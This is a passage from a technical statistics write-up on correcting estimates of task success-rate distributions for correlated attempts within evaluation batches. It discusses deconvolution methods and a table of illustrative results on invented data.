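Methods that estimate the whole noise distribution are harder to apply to task success rates. Delaigle and Van Keilegom explain that subtracting two measurements of the same person cancels the true value and leaves only noise. If the noise is symmetric and has the same distribution for everyone, that distribution can be estimated from these differences. Binomial noise generally meets neither condition. Subtracting two attempts from the same batch would also cancel the shared disturbance, which the evaluator needs to measure. Cai, Gu and Kenney (2021), in *Deconvolution density estimation with penalised MLE*, suggest measuring one quantity many times to obtain a sample of pure errors. Running one task hundreds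 of times would show the noise at that task's success rate but not at others.

*Bayesian Semiparametric Multivariate Density Deconvolution* (Sarkar, Pati and colleagues, 2014) describes the closest model with additive noise. It lets the size of the noise depend on the unknown true value, and estimates that relationship from people's repeated reports of what they ate in the last 24 hours. An evaluator could similarly let ρ vary with p, since a disturbance may affect some kinds of task more than others, but estimating that relationship would take several batches on many tasks.

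### Why the variance holds up better than the tails

If we overlook a correlation between attempts, the estimated mean success rate is still correct on average, because disturbances that average out over batches don't change p. The error affects the estimated variance moderately and the ends of the estimated distribution a great deal. For the table, we corrected the invented data for ρ and then fitted a beta distribution with the corrected mean and spread. The last column assumes 100 further attempts at each task, with an independent disturbance for each attempt.

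| Assumed ρ | SD of true rates | Share of tasks with p below 5% | Share unsolved after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.389 | 19% | 9.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.374 | 17% | 7.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.356 | 13% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.330 | 9% | 2.7% |

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the standard deviation by 15% but halves the share of very hard tasks and cuts the share still unsolved by nearly three quarters.

One reason is that higher moments depend on more correlated pairs of attempts, with one pair for the second moment, three for the third and six for the fourth. The noise correction in Hanson's formulas for Lord's model therefore grows in the ratio 1 to 3 to 6 across these moments. Reconstructing the shape of G then multiplies errors in the moments by large coefficients, whereas calculating the variance uses the second moment without scaling it.

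The other reason is that ρ describes only pairs of attempts. Two disturbances with the same ρ bias the variance equally but can have very different effects on runs of successes. For example, a task might have a true success rate of 5% and a within-batch correlation of 0.1. If the correlation comes from a cache that repeats the first answer for the whole batch one time in ten, the model gets four successes out of four about once in 200 batches. If the task's success rate instead varies between batches according to a beta distribution, this happens about once in 2,200 batches. Under the binomial model, it happens once in 160,000 batches.

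Estimating ρ is therefore enough to correct the variance, but correcting the tails also requires knowing how the disturbance works. An evaluator who cares about very hard or very reliable tasks should avoid this problem by running each attempt in a separate batch with its own independent disturbance, which keeps the counts binomial.
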